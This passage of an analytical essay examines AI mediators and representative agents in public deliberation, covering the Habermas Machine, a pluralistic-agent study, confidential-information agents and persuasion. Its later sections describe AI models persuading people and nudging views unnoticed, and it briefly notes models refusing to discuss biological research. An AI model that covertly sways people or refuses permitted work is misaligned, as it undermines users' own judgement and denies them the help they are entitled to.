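6. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

The counting rule has to work when drafts are similar. Suppose three of five people want to lower the voting age, and the machine has three nearly identical drafts in favour and one against. Each supporter has a different favourite among the drafts in favour, but prefers all of them to the draft against. If only first choices counted, the draft against would win with two votes. The machine instead uses a ranked voting rule such as the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. Each draft in favour beats the draft against by three to two, so one of them wins.

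### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Google DeepMind's researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

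Winning 56% of the time against amateurs is a modest success. The machine's speed probably matters more, since it takes seconds to do what takes a person several minutes.

The critiques also helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so another experiment included some new statements from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques. Groups still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

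Participants' own opinions moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person who joins the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise amounts to one person switching in every fifth discussion. Agreement did not rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions, but it did rise in rounds that a human mediator won, which suggests that mediation caused the rise, whether the mediator was a human or an AI.

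None of this shows that anyone became better informed. In 2023 the researchers used the machine for a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. They discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony or fact-finding of an ordinary assembly. Afterwards, the share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison had risen from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. These shifts are large, given that the only new evidence participants received was what others in the assembly happened to know.

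Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine does not check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a standard way to describe such tools, says that the machine "does not inform participants" and assumes they are already informed. An organiser would therefore have to add briefing materials and experts, which would take up much of the time saved.

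### How the machine treats minorities

In the first statements, the weight of minority opinions was almost exactly proportional to the minority's size. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, presumably because people who disliked the first draft had more to object to.

On a line where the majority's average opinion is 1 and the minority's is 0, a statement with a minority weight of 0.29 stands at 0.71, and one with a weight of 0.36 stands at 0.64. The researchers placed each text on such a line using software that turns text into numbers. For participants' opinions, the results explained about 41% of the variation in the positions participants had stated themselves, so the method locates a text only roughly. It can't show whether a statement kept the minority's reasons. A statement with the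 phrase "some of us have concerns" might score as a compromise without describing the concerns.

The minority gained more in the statements than in people's opinions. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority side grew in 20% to 26%. The minority may have lost the argument on its merits, or a fair-sounding text might have made it easier for people to give up a view that nobody had refuted. Only a test of what people had understood could distinguish these explanations.

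### What later work adds

In a second paper, from 2026, Tessler and colleagues point out that equal votes mean little if the machine predicts some people's votes badly. Language models may, for example, be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Suppose the machine predicts one person's choice between two statements correctly 90% of the time and another's only 60% of the time. On average, the first person adds a net 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of a vote to the statement she prefers, and the second adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The second person therefore has a quarter of the first person's influence, although the machine counts both ballots equally.

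One remedy is to show people their predicted votes and let them correct the predictions. *AI and Collective Decisions* describes a similar system. An AI interviewer talked to people for 45 minutes, and a model then predicted their support for policies such as a higher minimum wage. Each person could see their place on a chart and click "Disagree with prediction?" if it was wrong.

Scale is another difficulty, because the experiments used groups of no more than five people. With 1,000 opinions, the machine might produce bland statements that nobody objects to, and it would be hard to check that a statement reflects what people wrote. The 2026 paper suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in two further rounds. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage.

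However, this could make things worse for small groups. If 50 of the 1,000 residents share a concern, random seating would spread them over about 40 tables, and most of them would be the only person at the table to raise it. Each table might reasonably leave out a point that only one of its ten members made. The later rounds would then have no record that 50 people had made it.

Other critics object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views through discussion, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández added that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The machine's developers reply that a group statement can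 record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. That is a good answer for a discussion, but a fair description of the dispute is of little help to an AI developer that has to decide whether to release a model.

An organiser who asks an ordinary chatbot to summarise a discussion shouldn't expect it to represent minority views as well as the Habermas Machine did. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position* that language models' summaries often under-represent these views. The Habermas Machine's simulated election contributed most to its success with participants, and an ordinary summary has no such step.

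Even a perfect AI mediator mainly saves the organiser time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives to spare them this effort.

### Agents that argue for people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent asks a person for her views on a topic, asks her two follow-up questions, and then joins a group chat with four other agents. Each agent sends one message per round. After every round, another AI, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy, and its last draft is the group's decision. An agent can say what the person would probably accept, but it may not accept a proposal on her behalf or attribute anything to her that she did not say.

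The researchers first tried the system on 368 simulated people with life stories written by a language model. In 1,000 discussions, their agents wrote rules for AI swarms, large groups of agents that work together. The agents agreed so easily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. In 90% of cases, the simulated person found the rule she most wanted in her own group's policy, but in 69% she also found it in the policy of a group that had not included her agent. Most of the policies shared the same popular idea, and 916 of the 1,000 required human approval for some kinds of action.

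To create real conflicts, the researchers then gave agents a budget to divide among four priorities. On the economy, for example, the priorities were growth, protecting human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies and a basic income.

#### Measuring influence

Anthis and colleagues measured how close the group's final budget came to the one the person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × the sum of |person's share − group's share| over the four priorities

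This is the formula that Hadfield used to compare a sample with the world's population. In an invented example about privacy:

| Priority | Person | Group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before companies use data | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Limits on government surveillance | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Using as little data as possible | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| Ownership of and payment for data | 10% | 20% | 10 |

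The differences add up to 30. The formula halves this sum because each percentage point moved from one priority to another is counted twice, so the similarity is 100 − 15 = 85. Turning one budget into the other would require moving 15 per cent of the money.

A high score does not prove that an agent influenced the result, since a person with average views will be close to it anyway. In a second experiment, which used only Google's models, the average similarity was 75.0 for a person's own group and 68.8 for other groups that discussed the same topic. Having an agent in the group therefore raised similarity by about six points.

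#### What gave an agent more influence

The researchers randomly assigned the agents instructions, such as how long their messages should be, in 5,947 simulated discussions. They started 6,000 but dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. Agents had more influence when they wrote more, cooperated less or stated the person's preferred percentages. Asking for exaggerated percentages also helped, but less than asking for the person's real preferences. Agents that spoke later in a round did better. Whether they argued with logic or emotion made no significant difference.

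The experiment with Google's models confirmed these results and gives their size:

| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | 0.36 |
| One point less cooperative, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| Stating the real percentages | 2.45 |
| Exaggerating them | 2.12 |
| Speaking one place later | 0.44 |

These effects each look small but could add up. Going from 5 to 100 words per message would add 3.4 points, and going from fully cooperative to fully uncooperative would add 3.1. If the effects are independent, a person who made both changes and had her agent state her percentages would end up nine points closer to her preferred budget than someone who did the opposite on all three. That is more than the six points people gained on average from having an agent at all.

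Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those based on four other developers' models, and agents based on Mistral Large had the least. If people had to bring their own agents, those with better subscriptions or better instructions would have more say. Sanders worried that practised speakers would dominate a discussion, but agents might only replace that advantage with one in writing prompts. An organiser could reduce such advantages by giving everyone the same model, a fixed number of words and a random place in the order. Anthis and colleagues suggest similar limits but have not tested them.

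### What 746 people thought of it

In the next study, 746 Americans recruited through Prolific took part in three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one they joined the discussion themselves, in another an agent represented them, and in the third the Policy Writer interviewed them and then wrote the budget alone. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses.

In the direct discussion, each participant chatted with four AI agents that played the roles of other people, so nobody in this study deliberated with another person. The study compares talking to AI agents oneself with sending an AI agent to do it. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinions were evenly split, but participants had to imagine the human discussion.

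Most participants preferred to speak for themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the fairness gap. The satisfaction figure depends on which of their three measures one uses. The first two columns show each process's lead over the single AI in standard deviations.

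| | Agents | Direct discussion | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The last row gives the researchers' own figure, which differs slightly from 0.25 / 0.30 because of rounding. The 68% comes from the most favourable of the three measures, but all three give the same order. Agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly on fairness.

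Satisfaction also doesn't show that an agent argued well. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but one wrote that hers was "steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative were happier with being represented. Such agents also have more influence, so everyone has a reason to ask for a stubborn one, and a discussion among stubborn agents may have little value.

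Participants' own budgets changed by 15.4 percentage points on average after a direct discussion and by 13.9 after an agent represented them. Some of this change would probably have happened without either process, because people who divide 100 points twice seldom give the same answer. The researchers could have measured this with a control group that divided the points twice without any discussion. The 1.5-point difference between the two processes is statistically significant, and it supports Enríquez and colleagues' worry about delegation. They argue that deliberation changes and improves people's preferences because people do it themselves, so AI should help them deliberate and not do it for them.

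The surveys contained no factual questions about the topics, so they can't show whether either process left people better informed. The agents had little opportunity to teach anyone, because they were instructed to keep most messages between 5 and 15 words long and each discussion had only three rounds.

### Letting agents see secrets

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could help with policies that depend on information companies and governments can't readily share. This would be very useful for decisions about releasing dangerous models, where there are good reasons to keep many facts secret. But the researchers acknowledge that their agents had no confidential information, so the study did not test this use.

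Under this proposal, an agent would interview the hospital manager from the earlier example, who depends on software that a new model can break into. The agent would then read a confidential file on how many hospital systems are vulnerable and how long repairs will take. It would argue on her behalf for or against the model's release, and she would learn only the decision.

The interview takes place before the agent sees the file, and the file may raise questions that the manager never considered. For example, she may have said that hospitals should finish their repairs before the release. The file then shows that repairs will take two years, while a competitor will probably publish a similar model in six months. Asking her whether she would still want to wait would reveal the secret, so the agent has to guess.

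The file also comes from the developer. The agent can't inspect the unreleased model, so it can't tell whether the developer has left out a failed test. The developer would still know more about the model than either the manager or the agent. An independent tester would have to write the file, or at least check it.

Then the agent has to keep the secret from the person it works for. If the manager could question it afterwards, so could an attacker who had signed up as a participant. Even the agent's final position might reveal some of it. If the manager had said she would oppose the release only if hospital systems were at risk, and her agent opposed it, she would know that they were.

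#### How the represented person could check

The manager could test her agent before it sees anything secret. The organiser could describe 20 invented releases, have the manager and her agent decide on each separately, and compare their answers. If they agreed on 18, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 70% and 97%. The test would expose a bad agent, although a real file might contain a problem unlike any of the 20.

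She could also give the agent conditional instructions, such as opposing the release if repairs to hospital systems will take more than three months. Once the file is no longer secret, she could check whether the agent followed them. Such instructions make the agent more accountable but leave it less room to use its judgement, and a long enough list of conditions would make the agent unnecessary.

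If 1,000 people had agents, the organiser could choose 50 of those people by lottery to read the file under a confidentiality agreement and decide for themselves. The organiser would then publish how often the 50 agreed with their own agents. This would be the most convincing check, but the organiser could then simply ask these 50 informed, randomly chosen people to make the recommendation instead of the agents.

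Researchers could test the general claim without a real secret. They could give agents an invented confidential file, let them deliberate, and then show the file to the people they represented. If most of those people disagreed with what their agents had done, nobody should use such agents for real secrets.

British courts have a similar arrangement for some national security cases. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but normally can't discuss the case with him afterwards. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that the government must tell a person under a control order enough about the allegations for him to instruct his advocate effectively. The same rule would make sense for AI agents. The hospital manager should at least know that the decision involves a choice between slow repairs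 and a competing model.

#### Whether the preference is informed

The manager lacks the facts that the agent has, and the agent has no preference of its own, so neither has an informed preference about the release. The agent predicts what she would want if she had those facts.

Such predictions can be valuable. The statistical method for estimating the information effect also predicts what people would want if they knew more, and it uses much less information than an interview provides. But analysts can compare that estimate with the answers of well-informed people, and they can't check the agents this way if nobody outside the company knows the secret. A company could reasonably treat the agents' conclusions as advice about what informed people might want, but it would be misleading to announce that it had consulted 1,000 people about the secret facts and that they had approved.

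### Persuasion and the sponsor's model

The models that run these consultations can also change people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Their 2025 study of political persuasion found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so people can leave a conversation with an AI more convinced but less well informed.

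These studies show what AI can do when its task is to persuade. The organiser of a consultation would give it a different task, but a model can influence people without being told to, and without anyone noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. An AI interviewer that helps people put their views into words could have the same effect before the discussion begins.

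One biased AI mediator can distort a consultation's results more than many biased human mediators. Suppose that 100 human mediators each push their groups by about five percentage points, some one way and some the other. Their biases mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 5 / √100 = 0.5 points. If one model mediates all 100 groups and pushes each of them five points in the same direction, the error is still five points, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

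In the virtual assembly with the Habermas Machine, opinions shifted in a consistent direction across groups on about five of the nine questions. Google DeepMind's researchers checked whether people had moved towards a position because the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check measured only how far a statement leaned towards one side, so it would not have detected a persuasive choice of arguments or words.

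This gives a sponsor a new way to capture a consultation, because it could still affect the result by supplying the model even if it left the agenda, the briefing and the choice of participants entirely to others. In the study with 746 people, a Google model interviewed the participants, argued on their behalf, played the other members of the group and wrote the policy. The topics included questions in which Google has an obvious interest, such as whether AI companies should pay higher taxes and whether developers should be responsible when people use their AI to create biological weapons.

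Nothing suggests that the model favoured Google's interests, and the researchers were more open than most sponsors. They published their prompts, which include details that participants could not have noticed. For example, the Policy Writer had to make "real changes" in every new draft, usually by moving at least one priority by ten or more points unless the group clearly favoured the existing draft. They also promise to release their code and data.

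But a prompt shows only what the developers asked the model to do. In the simulated discussions, the agents ran on different companies' models, while the Policy Writer always ran on Google's. The researchers could repeat some of these discussions with other companies' models as the Policy Writer and compare how much money goes to taxes and accountability. In a real consultation, the organiser could use another company's model as the mediator for a random half of the groups. If the two halves reached different results, participants and the public would know that the choice of model had affected the outcome. If the results matched, the models might still share a bias that favours AI companies in general, so some groups should also have a human mediator.

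The 2026 paper on the Habermas Machine asks who should be responsible for training and running such systems but does not answer the question. In consultations about AI, the company whose product is under discussion should at least not have that responsibility.
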